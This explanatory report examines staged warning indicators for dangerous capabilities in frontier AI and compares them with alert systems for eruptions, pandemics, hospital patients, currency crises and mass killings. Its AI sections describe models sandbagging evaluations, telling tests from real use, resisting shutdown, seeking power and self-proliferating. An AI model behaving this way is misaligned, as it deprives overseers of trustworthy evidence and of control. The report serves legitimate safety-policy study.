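# Staged warning indicators for dangerous capabilities in frontier AI

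## What is a staged warning indicator for a dangerous AI capability?

A staged warning indicator is an observable sign that an AI system is moving towards a capability that could cause severe harm, and is one of a series of such signs expected to appear in a particular order. For example, a test result showing that a model can find a known flaw in a piece of software becomes a staged warning indicator once somebody has argued that models will be able to find flaws before they can exploit them, and exploit them before they can take over a network. The result then indicates roughly how far the model is from being able to take over a network. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers have proposed or adopted such sequences to help decide when to test a model more rigorously, when to add safeguards and when to stop training it.

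Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, define it as models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the frontier moves as AI improves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, and it counts agents as well as models. An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools and with little human help. Including agents matters for warnings because an agent can often do things that its model could not do alone.

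A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine, including cyber attack, help with acquiring weapons, manipulation of people, the building of new AI systems, and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of the computers it runs on and spreads. They had in mind harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that tests frontier models, suggests a lower threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A model can pick up these capabilities in general training without anyone having sought them, so someone has to test for them.

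Capability evaluation means giving a model tasks, from exam questions to practical exercises, and recording what it can do. Some tests, such as uplift studies, measure people instead. An uplift study compares how well people do at a task with and without the AI system.

The result depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the effort they make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out the best a model can do. Under METR's template, testers should make as much effort as a malicious actor with a full copy of the model might, including training it to attempt harmful tasks. Less effort can make a model look weaker than it is. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance.

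A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability levels to safeguards, mainly through if-then commitments. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), *if* a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, *then* it will strengthen security, control access and monitor use. The "if" could also refer to the computing power used in training, or to an estimated probability of harm. Most developers chose capabilities because, as *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, explains, computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and estimates of the probability of harm are still too unreliable to base commitments on.

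### A sequence for cyber attack

A precursor is a simpler capability, or another observable sign, that people expect to appear before a given dangerous capability. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) uses a stricter definition, taken from the event trees of nuclear safety. It defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which the dangerous act is impossible. In the paper's example, a thief breaking into a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which takes good hand-eye coordination and a knowledge of mechanisms. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool.

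For cyber attack a simple sequence might run like this:

1. The model finds known flaws in software.
2. It writes code that exploits them.
3. It chains several steps, for instance breaking into one machine, finding a password there and using it to enter another.
4. It completes an attack on a whole network unaided, choosing its own route and evading the defenders.

The steps roughly follow the way Shevlane and colleagues divided cyber-offence into discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and then making good decisions inside a network without being detected.

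The danger threshold is the capability level on this ladder at which severe harm becomes possible without stronger safeguards. The trigger is the indicator value, set below the danger threshold, at which a stated action is due. If the danger threshold is step 4, the trigger could be step 3. Lead time is the time between the warning and what it warns of. Response time is the time needed to put adequate safeguards in place after the warning.

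For example, if testers see a model reach step 3 in January and another model reaches step 4 in September, the lead time is eight months. That is enough if the developer needs five months to secure its systems, build filters and vet its users. If it needs ten, its safeguards will be two months late, even though the warning was correct.

The warning comes only when a test reveals the step, which may be some time after the model became able to do it. METR's template calls for new tests whenever training has used four times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) than for the last model tested. It also calls for tests at least every six months, since better prompts and tools can improve a model after training. A trigger has to allow for the time between tests. Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), explicitly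 does this with "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. The company says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress is too fast for the existing safety margin.

Precursor tasks are better for showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for showing that it is close to having one. METR's template calls for tasks chosen so that a model that can't do them very likely lacks the dangerous capability too. Failure is therefore reassuring, provided that the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. Success removes that reassurance but doesn't show how near the danger is, since a model that writes working exploits could be weeks or years away from being able to attack a network unaided.

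### Hits, false alarms and the two demands

A warning can turn out in four ways:

| | Dangerous capability arrives within the stated period | Dangerous capability does not arrive within it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator gives a warning | Hit | False alarm |
| Indicator stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

The stated period is essential. Without one, nobody could ever call a warning false, because the danger might still come. It also helps to be clear that what arrives, in this table, is the capability and not an attack. If a model reaches step 4 and good safeguards keep attackers away from it, the warning was still a hit. (If the developer heeds the warning and halts training, so that no model reaches step 4, the case is harder to classify.)

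The rarity of the danger affects the number of false alarms, and in practice the right-hand column is also hard to fill in, because that requires cases in which the danger never came. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims advance warnings with a counted rate of false alarms in its own test setting, but concedes that frontier developers have no such cases, because they train each model once, with no comparison run in which something blocked the capability.

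A staged warning system works only if the precursors appear before the dangerous capability and the lead time they provide is longer than the time needed to respond.

If a dangerous capability strictly requires a precursor, the precursor should by definition appear first. But it is hard to know whether a skill that a human burglar or hacker needs is also necessary for an AI system. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can sometimes supply a missing skill, or the model can outsource it to hired workers or other AI systems. A model that is poor at finding flaws might still carry out the rest of an attack if someone gives it a flaw, and so become dangerous without passing step 1. Researchers also know of no precursor for most capabilities of concern. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* acknowledges this and contrasts these capabilities with induction heads (small circuits that help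 language models continue repeated patterns), which have a known precursor.

A necessary precursor may give no advance warning of a dangerous capability, because both can appear in the same new model. Shevlane and colleagues warn that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes forecasts from smaller models much harder. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives abrupt emergence as one reason to prepare for many futures rather than only the likeliest. It adds that if-then commitments partly avoid the problem, since they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. That seems right, but the trigger still has to come early enough for people to respond before the danger arrives, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards against weapons and cyber risks may take considerable resources and lead time.

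### Three kinds of indicator

The cyber sequence uses only evidence of what a model *can* do. Shevlane and colleagues separate this from a model's propensity, which is what it *tends* to do, such as whether it resists being shut down, pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, or seeks power. Incidents that have already happened in the world are another kind of indicator.

Whether a model's capabilities or its inclinations matter more depends on the danger. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal supplies the intent, and the model's inclinations matter mainly because they affect whether it refuses to help. When the danger is that a model acts against its developer, its inclinations matter as much as its capabilities. For both cases, Shevlane and colleagues offer the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause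 extreme harm, assuming misuse or bad inclinations. Under this rule, evidence that a model tends to behave safely can justify releasing it with strong controls, but does not cancel a capability warning.

Tendencies are also harder to measure than capabilities. If a model states in a test that it does not mind being shut down, that is little evidence of how it would behave given a real opportunity to prevent it. A bad tendency can also make capability tests less reliable. A model may sandbag, meaning that it performs below its ability in an evaluation, possibly to avoid restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a low score is weaker evidence of a missing capability than it used to be.

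Incidents avoid that weakness because they show what a system did outside the laboratory. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. By then the harm has occurred, so the incident can only serve as a warning of something worse. Near misses would be more useful as early signs, but they fall outside that definition. The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

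### Where the idea came from

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes set out the main elements of a staged warning indicator. They proposed that developers look for "early warning signs" in weaker models before a large training run, using both earlier models and experimental ones built in preparation for it, and then keep testing during the run. They also wanted tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could track a capability as it approached a possible danger threshold.

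The first developer policies followed that year, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and, in December, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By the end of 2024, Pistillo and Stix had found partial lists of precursors in these policies and in documents released with new models. Anthropic, for example, had listed navigating computer systems, accumulating resources and exploiting software flaws among the simpler precursors of a model's ability to operate autonomously.

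On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to check whether a model had breached them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". The quoted clause commits them to tracking a model's distance from the threshold, whereas a pass-or-fail check might have satisfied the rest of the text. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

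Scientists from around the world called for early-warning thresholds by name in Venice in September 2024, at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked for capability levels at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". An earlier meeting in Beijing had drawn the red lines. Noema's reprint of the statement, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, summarises them as covering systems that replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Models below the early-warning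 thresholds would need only limited testing. Above them, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe, before any further training or deployment. The wording is looser than the name suggests, since a model that "may cross" a red line could already be very close to it. METR's template uses the term early-warning threshold differently, to mean a score below which a developer can feel confident that a model has *not* reached the hazardous level.

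Pistillo and Stix took up the Venice proposal three months later and added a "zoning taxonomy", which arranges precursors by their closeness to a red line. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), published later by their employer, Apollo Research, recommends precursors as finer tripwires for company policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking indicators but advises against letting them trigger responses automatically. It argues that capability thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, that people dispute their significance when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

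Supporters of staged warnings argue that dangerous capabilities are made up of simpler ones, that testers can detect these simpler capabilities first, and that developers and governments can decide in advance how to respond when they appear. Sceptics reply that a model may develop a dangerous capability without first showing the expected signs, or may progress from the last sign to the dangerous capability faster than anyone can respond.

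## How well do staged warnings work for eruptions, epidemics, patients and financial crises?

Volcanologists, epidemiologists, hospital staff and economists have used staged warnings long enough to check them against what happened. Their records are the best available evidence on whether warning signs appear before an event and leave time to act. The results vary considerably, partly because people count successes differently.

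### Volcanic alert levels

The US Geological Survey set up its present four alert levels in 2006 and borrowed their names from the weather service's storm and flood warnings, according to Big Island Video News' *Volcano Watch Volcano Alert Level Aviation Color Code Explained* (2022). The definitions below follow the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

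| Level | State of the volcano |
|---|---|
| NORMAL | At its usual quiet background |
| ADVISORY | Unrest above the known background |
| WATCH | Heightened or escalating unrest, with an eruption more likely at some uncertain time; or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
| WARNING | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

Volcano observatories judge unrest mainly from earthquakes, swelling of the ground and escaping gas. Rising magma should produce all three signs because it breaks rock, pushes the surrounding ground outward and releases sulphur dioxide.

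A WATCH gives no period in which an eruption is expected, so it cannot be counted as a false alarm if none follows. The scheme handles missing data more carefully. If a volcano has too few instruments to establish that it is quiet, the observatory marks it "unassigned" rather than normal in the parallel colour code for aviation.

Warnings can skip levels. On 26 November 2022, Big Island Video News listed Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, at ADVISORY. The volcano began to erupt late the next evening, and the observatory raised the alert level straight to WARNING.

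**Pinatubo, 1991.** The best-known success came from an older scheme with five levels. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years, and nobody had monitored it before steam explosions opened new vents on 2 April 1991. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes how their Philippine and American team looked for the cause. Hot groundwater or ordinary movement on a fault would have released little sulphur dioxide. On 13 May the team measured about 500 tonnes a day, and over the next two weeks emissions rose tenfold, which the team took to mean that magma was rising.

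They introduced the five levels on the same day and started at level 2. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks, level 4 meant within 24 hours, and level 5 meant that it had begun. The team raised the alert to level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5 on 9 June. Large explosions began on 12 June and the eruption peaked on 15 June. By then more than 60,000 people had fled, and the team estimates that over 20,000 of them would otherwise have died. Between 200 and 300 people died, most of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash.

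According to *FIRE and MUD*, the scientific volume on the eruption, a little over two months passed between the first confirmed precursors and the massive eruptions, but the clearest signs appeared only in the last ten days or so. Anyone who waited for level 3 had a week before the first large explosions. That was enough to move 14,500 people from the American air base at Clark, though Punongbayan and colleagues admit that the volcano almost overtook them. The warnings did not reach everyone. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 people for *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, and 29 per cent said that they had learned of the hazard by seeing the explosions of 12 June.

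The team was also partly right by luck. One reason it went to level 3 was a false report of a new spine of lava, and it went to level 5 after a mistaken sighting of a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash). The second error probably saved lives, because it persuaded more people to leave before the large eruptions started. But the two errors make the sequence of 5, 7 and 9 June weaker evidence for the scheme than it looks.

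The Pinatubo team meant the phrase "eruption possible within 2 weeks" to describe the volcano's state, but journalists and the public read it as a prediction. When 24 hours passed at level 4 without an explosion, they complained that the scientists had been wrong. The scheme also required the team to wait a set time after activity fell before lowering the alert level, because earthquakes often die away shortly before an eruption, once the magma has no more rock to break.

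**Guadeloupe, 1976.** Fifteen years earlier, similar signs led to a very different result at La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives the timeline. Recorded earthquakes rose from the usual 15 or so a month to more than 600 by June 1976 and almost 6,000 in August. Steam explosions began on 8 July. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative on the island, ordered 73,600 people to leave.

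The feared magma eruption never happened. There were 26 steam explosions, and nobody died. The evacuation cost about 342 million dollars at the exchange rates of the time. The scientists quarreled in public, which damaged trust in them for decades.

Much of the alarm arose because in August some of the scientists thought they had found fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that new magma was near the surface. The material was actually from an eruption in 1530. Estimates of the odds also varied widely. On 10 August one visiting expert put the chance that magma was present at 25 per cent, and the chance of a large eruption if magma was present at 50 per cent, making the overall chance of a large eruption about one in eight. Six days later the prefect put the chance that *nothing* would happen at one in 10,000.

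Hincks and colleagues assessed whether the evacuation was a mistake using a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and observable signs in which each link carries a probability. Seven volcanologists estimated the links, and the network combined them with what observers knew in 1976. For 31 August it gave a probability of about 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for an eruption of magma. These figures are less reliable than they appear, because the volcanologists could not fully forget what their field had learned since 1976. Still, a 40 per cent chance of a deadly eruption is a good reason to move people. Warnings issued at that probability would be false six times out of ten, but acting on each of them would still be justified.

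A hit rate for volcanic alerts cannot be calculated from famous cases. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) came much closer to one in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, which compares alert levels with what happened in 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They looked at the 30 days before each eruption and sorted the alerts as follows.

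| What the observatory did | Eruptions |
|---|---|
| Missed: no increase in the alert level before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late: first increase after the eruption had begun | 76 |
| Premature: increased, then lowered again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost: increased beforehand, but not to a high enough level | 28 |
| Timely: increased in steps and at a suitably high level when the eruption began | 10 |

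Observatories gave advance warning of 38 eruptions, about one in five, counting cases where they almost succeeded. Without those cases, the figure is one in twenty.

False alarms are harder to count. Winson and colleagues found that a third of all alerts ended without an eruption in the next 30 days, which implies about 59 such alerts. Combined with the table, this gives roughly 102 alerts that observatories raised before any eruption, of which 38, or 37 per cent, were still in force when one began. Most advance alerts were therefore not followed by an eruption while in force, and most eruptions had no advance alert.

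Winson and colleagues count the 59 alerts as appropriate rather than false because they checked the reports and found real unrest behind them. On that basis, 55 per cent of all alerts were right. Both ways of counting are reasonable. An alert level that describes the volcano's present state was correct whenever the volcano was restless, but for a family deciding whether to leave home, an alert not followed by an eruption was a false alarm. The study could not count the remaining outcome, correctly raising no alert, because nobody records the many small episodes of unrest for which no observatory raised one.

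The overall figure also hides large differences, and some of them are encouraging:

- **Size of eruption.** Observatories gave timely warning of only 3 per cent of the small eruptions, which include puffs of ash and steam blasts with hardly any precursors. For eruptions one step larger the figure was 12 per cent, and if "almost" is included about 30 per cent of the larger eruptions had some advance warning. Only six eruptions in the sample were bigger still, too few to say anything about the sort of disaster that Pinatubo was.
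- **Type of volcano.** Some volcanoes have an open vent and erupt often. Others are sealed, and magma has to break its way out. Sealed volcanoes had some advance warning in 29 per cent of cases and open ones in 15 per cent. But alerts without an eruption were also commoner at the sealed ones, at 42 per cent against 28.
- **Instruments.** At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14 per cent of eruptions had an appropriate alert. With three or four, plus measurements of gas or ground movement, 43 per cent did. This is the largest difference in the study, although it rests on the equipment that each volcano had most recently, which may be better than what it had at the time of the eruption.

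Experience alone did not help much, since the number of times a volcano erupted in the period had no overall relationship to how good its alerts were.

Alert levels also depend on human judgement. In 2013 the Indonesian authorities kept Sinabung volcano below the highest level while it was throwing ash 7 to 10 kilometres into the air, because few people were in danger. They raised it to the highest level only when a collapse of the lava dome looked likely. In the study's categories, such restraint can look like a failure of the science. Winson and colleagues suspect that observatories more often hold back for worse reasons, such as fear of alarming the public or hurting tourism. Because missed and late alerts outnumbered premature ones by about thirty to one, they recommend raising alert levels more readily, while there is still considerable doubt.

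### The WHO's pandemic phases

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) graded the threat of pandemic influenza in six phases:

1. Influenza viruses circulate in animals, with no reports that they infect people.
2. An animal virus has infected people.
3. There are scattered human cases or small clusters, but the virus does not spread well enough between people to sustain an outbreak.
4. The virus spreads from person to person well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community.
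5. There are sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region.
6. There are also community outbreaks in another country, in a different region.

All six describe where a virus is and how it spreads. None of them depends on how ill it makes people.

The lower phases were supposed to give early warning. For several years before 2009 the scale stood at phase 3 because of H5N1, a bird flu that killed many of the people it infected but rarely passed between them. Then a different virus, the H1N1 "swine flu", was detected in North America in April 2009, when it was already spreading from person to person. Nobody had tracked it through phases 1 to 3. The WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June. All three declarations came within a little over six weeks, and each confirmed spread that had already happened.

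Phase 6 was correct by the definitions, because the virus was in several regions. The WHO itself described the pandemic's severity as moderate. *Fineberg*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, CIDRAP, gives later estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths, similar to a fairly mild flu season, although the victims were younger and so lost more years of life. Many people had taken the top of a six-step scale to mean the worst possible danger, and when the danger turned out to be smaller, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating.

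The WHO asked an outside committee to review its response to the swine flu pandemic. Two news reports on the committee's draft findings, published on the same day in March 2011, gave nearly opposite impressions. CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011) led with the committee's rejection of the charge that the WHO had overstated the threat, while Cheng's *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (2011) led with the committee's criticisms of the WHO. The committee thought the WHO had performed well in many ways, but it called the definition of a pandemic and the phases "needlessly complex" and objected to the WHO keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also warned that a severe pandemic could kill tens of millions of people. *Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Fineberg, 2015), by the committee's chairman, later drew lessons for the next pandemic.

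In 2013 the WHO replaced the six phases with four broad ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also stopped tying national measures to the global phase, so governments now base them on their own risk assessments. Severity is now assessed separately from spread. Separating the two seems right, because a single number for both would make a mild virus that spreads fast look worse than a deadly one that has barely begun to spread.

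A hit rate for the phases would mean little, because they were in use for only one pandemic. Only three others had occurred in the century before it, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. That is too few to show how often a virus at phase 3 goes on to phase 6, which is what someone deciding how to respond at phase 3 would most want to know.

### The National Early Warning Score

British hospitals, by contrast, have a huge number of cases and take measurements every few hours. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) turns a patient's vital signs into one number that indicates how likely the patient is to get suddenly and dangerously worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *Executive summary* (2017) says that the original score dates from 2012 and that hospitals across the National Health Service and abroad have adopted it. The current version, NEWS2, dates from 2017.

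A nurse measures breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each of the six scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more, so the total runs from 0 to 20. Here is an invented patient with a chest infection, scored with the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

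| Measurement | 8 a.m. | Points | 1 p.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 115 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 95 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2** | | **6** |

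At 1 p.m. the patient's breathing is a bit fast and their blood pressure a bit low, but no single reading is alarming. The score works by adding up small changes that a busy nurse might dismiss one at a time.

Each total score has a set response. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) treats 0 to 4 as low risk, 5 or 6 as the main threshold for an urgent response, and 7 or more as high risk, which calls for a team with critical care skills. A single measurement that scores 3 also requires an urgent review on the ward, because a low total could otherwise mask a dangerous change in, for example, consciousness. The score also determines when the patient is next checked. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the minimum frequency is every 12 hours for a score of 0, every 4 to 6 hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or more.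 So at 8 a.m. the invented patient was due another check by 2 p.m., and the rise to 6 now means hourly checks and an immediate call to the medical team. None of the other systems in this section so plainly shortens the gap between measurements as the danger grows.

Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* describes the score as validated, and English guidance on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses its thresholds to decide how quickly patients should get antibiotics. But a score can be validated for its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags beforehand, or for its predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate. When deterioration is rare, sensitivity can be high while predictive value is low. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate in the next day, and that the score flags 8 of them along with 100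 of the other 990. Its sensitivity is 80 per cent, but its predictive value is 8 in 108, or about 7 per cent.

Hospitals can tolerate many such false alarms because each one only requires a clinician to check on a patient, whereas the authorities in Guadeloupe had to move 73,600 people. Treatment also makes false alarms harder to count, since a patient whom the team reaches in time doesn't collapse, and the warning may then be counted as a false alarm.

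### The signals method for currency crises

A currency crisis is a sudden fall in a currency's value, or an attack on the currency that drains the central bank's reserves. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring economic series that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. A series signals a possible crisis within the next 24 months when it crosses its threshold. Of the four systems, this is the only one whose designers fixed the warning period in advance and chose thresholds by counting the errors they produced.

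For each indicator, every month in the historical record falls into one of four boxes.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is then

[B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)].

The ratio divides the share of calm months in which the indicator gave a false signal by the share of pre-crisis months in which it gave a good one. Lower is better, and an indicator that fired at random would score 1. A stricter threshold produces fewer false signals but misses more crises, and *Leading indicators of currency crises*, a working-paper version, explains that the thresholds are meant to balance those two risks. In practice, the economists tried a range of thresholds for each indicator and kept the one with the lowest ratio.

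The ratio favours indicators that seldom signal, and a good ratio can hide many false or missed warnings, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country has 240 months of data, 48 of which fall in the two years before a crisis. An indicator signals in 12 of those 48 months and in 12 of the other 192. Its ratio is 0.0625 ÷ 0.25, or 0.25, which is very good, and a signal raises the chance of a crisis from the base rate of 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Yet half of the signals are false, and the indicator gives no signal in three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. Those missed months are less damaging than they sound, since one good signal in the two years before a crisis could be enough.

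The best indicators in the original study were a real exchange rate far from its trend, exports, share prices, output, and the ratio of broad money (cash and bank deposits) to the central bank's foreign reserves. Most of these make economic sense. For example, an overvalued currency hurts exporters, and a central bank with small reserves cannot defend the exchange rate for long if people rush to change their deposits into dollars. The worst indicators were imports, bank deposits and the ratio of lending to deposit interest rates, which did no better than chance. When economists applied the same method to banking crises, the real exchange rate was again the best indicator and imports were the worst.

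In emerging economies, the start of a banking crisis typically comes before a currency crash and is one of the better signs that a crash is coming. The crash then makes the banks' troubles worse, so the two are not cleanly separate stages.

The financial crises that began in Asia in 1997 were a harder test of the method, because the economists had chosen their thresholds using earlier data. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, Edison extended the system at the US Federal Reserve and judged that it did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998, but had several weaknesses. Anticipating some of them is a modest result, because the method counts a signal as correct if a crisis follows at any time in the next two years. A finance minister might learn from such a signal that the country is vulnerable, but would learn little about when to act.

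There may also be a limit to how good such a system can get, because a forecast of a financial crisis, unlike a forecast of an eruption, can change when the event happens. Berg and Pattillo (1999) begin their test of crisis prediction by doubting that a currency could fall sharply and predictably when speculators look ahead. If everyone could see a crash coming in June, they would sell in May and cause the crash then.

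### What the better systems have in common

Of the four fields, patient monitoring with NEWS is best placed to give warning, followed by the monitoring of well-instrumented volcanoes. Both have many recorded events to learn from, a physical mechanism that links the signs to the danger, and measurements that continue as the danger builds. A new field may lack one of these, so it matters which contributes most to a useful warning.

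Records of past events seem to be the easiest part of a warning system to replace. The Pinatubo team had no record of how the volcano had behaved before earlier eruptions, but they had alert schemes borrowed from Papua New Guinea, Alaska and California, and they understood magma well enough to know that rising sulphur dioxide was a bad sign. Currency crises provide dozens of past cases and monthly data, but the warning signals are still imprecise because the mechanism depends on people's expectations and changes from one crisis to the next.

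But understanding a mechanism in general is not enough without the right measurement at the right time. The scientists at La Soufrière knew that fresh glass would mean new magma, but they misidentified the glass. Epidemiologists understood how an animal virus could become a human one, but nobody was testing the animals and people in which H1N1 was making that change. The rise from 14 to 43 per cent when volcanoes have a few more instruments also suggests that measurement matters, despite the weakness of that comparison.

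Only a large number of past events can show how often a warning system is wrong. The Pinatubo team could warn without that record, but they could not have said how often a volcano at level 3 goes on to erupt. Nor could the WHO have said how often a virus at phase 3 goes on to cause a pandemic. Anyone who sets triggers for a capability that no AI system has yet shown is in the same position. They may well give a good warning, but they will have no record from which to judge how reliable it is.

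## How well do staged warnings work when people are preparing the harm?

People who are preparing a massacre, a nuclear weapon or an invasion can hide their work, and they can change their plans once they know which signs others are watching for, whereas a volcano does not react to being monitored. Warning systems for these dangers must deal with concealment as well as rare events and poor data, so they are a closer match for some AI risks than warning systems for volcanoes or high blood pressure.

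### The ten stages of genocide

The best-known staged model of genocide is the work of Gregory Stanton, a former law professor who founded the campaign group Genocide Watch. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network (2023), he first developed it in 1987 and presented it to the US State Department in 1996 as a briefing paper with eight stages. He added discrimination and persecution in 2012. The current version, Stanton's *The Ten Stages of Genocide*, has this order:

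1. Classification: people divide the population into "us" and "them".
2. Symbolization: names, colours or badges mark out the groups.
3. Discrimination: the dominant group denies others their rights.
4. Dehumanization: propaganda likens the victims to animals or disease.
5. Organization: a state or militia trains and arms the killers.
6. Polarization: extremists drive the groups apart and silence moderates.
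7. Preparation: leaders plan the killing.
8. Persecution: the authorities single out victims, seize their property or confine them.
9. Extermination.
10. Denial.

Stanton numbers the stages of genocide but has never claimed that they are a countdown. In *The Eight Stages of Genocide*, Stanton (1998) called genocide predictable "but not inexorable" and wrote that the process is not linear, although later stages must logically follow earlier ones, which continue to operate throughout. In the current text, he notes that stages occur simultaneously. A country at stage 5 is therefore not halfway to genocide in any measurable sense. Stage 10 can't serve as a warning because the killing has already happened.

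The early stages are also very common. Stanton himself writes that all cultures have categories for "us and them". Every country is therefore always at stage 1, so stage 1 can't be used to tell which countries are in danger. Legal discrimination has lasted for generations in many places without leading to mass killing.

Critics object to how Stanton arrived at the stages. The Perpetrator Studies Network describes him as working from some of the most famous genocides, including the Holocaust and the Armenian and Cambodian cases, and not from a sample that included countries where no genocide occurred. Wikipedia's *Ten stages of genocide* describes a much broader basis, in analyses of scores of genocides, but the objection would still apply because all of those cases ended in genocide. Stanton's cases can show that genocides pass through the stages but can't show how many societies reach stage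 4 or 6 and go no further, so nobody can work out a false-alarm rate from them.

This matters less to the many people who use the stages as a guide to prevention. The Montreal Holocaust Museum's *The ten stages of genocide* pairs each stage with a remedy, such as, at stage 1, building institutions that include everyone. Such institutions are worth building even if most societies at stage 1 are in no danger. But anyone considering sending troops would want to know how likely genocide is.

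### Forecasting mass killings with statistics

Statistical forecasters start with all countries in all years, including the great majority in which nothing happened. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics the US government has funded since the 1990s, built such models for genocide, civil wars and collapses of government. Its main model needed only a few inputs, including the type of government, infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries.

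The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, forecasts mass killings specifically and has published a detailed check of its own record. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* gives the project's definition: an armed group kills at least 1,000 non-combatants within a year because of their group identity. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* explains the method. Researchers collect about 30 possible risk factors for about 160 countries and fit a logistic regression, which turns the factors into a probability between 0 and 1:

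probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a risk factor, such as infant mortality, and each b is its weight, estimated from past data. A further step shrinks the weights of factors that add little to the prediction and removes some of those factors. The result is the estimated chance that a new mass killing will start in that country within two years. The strongest predictors include a history of mass killing, a large population, high infant mortality and ethnic divisions.

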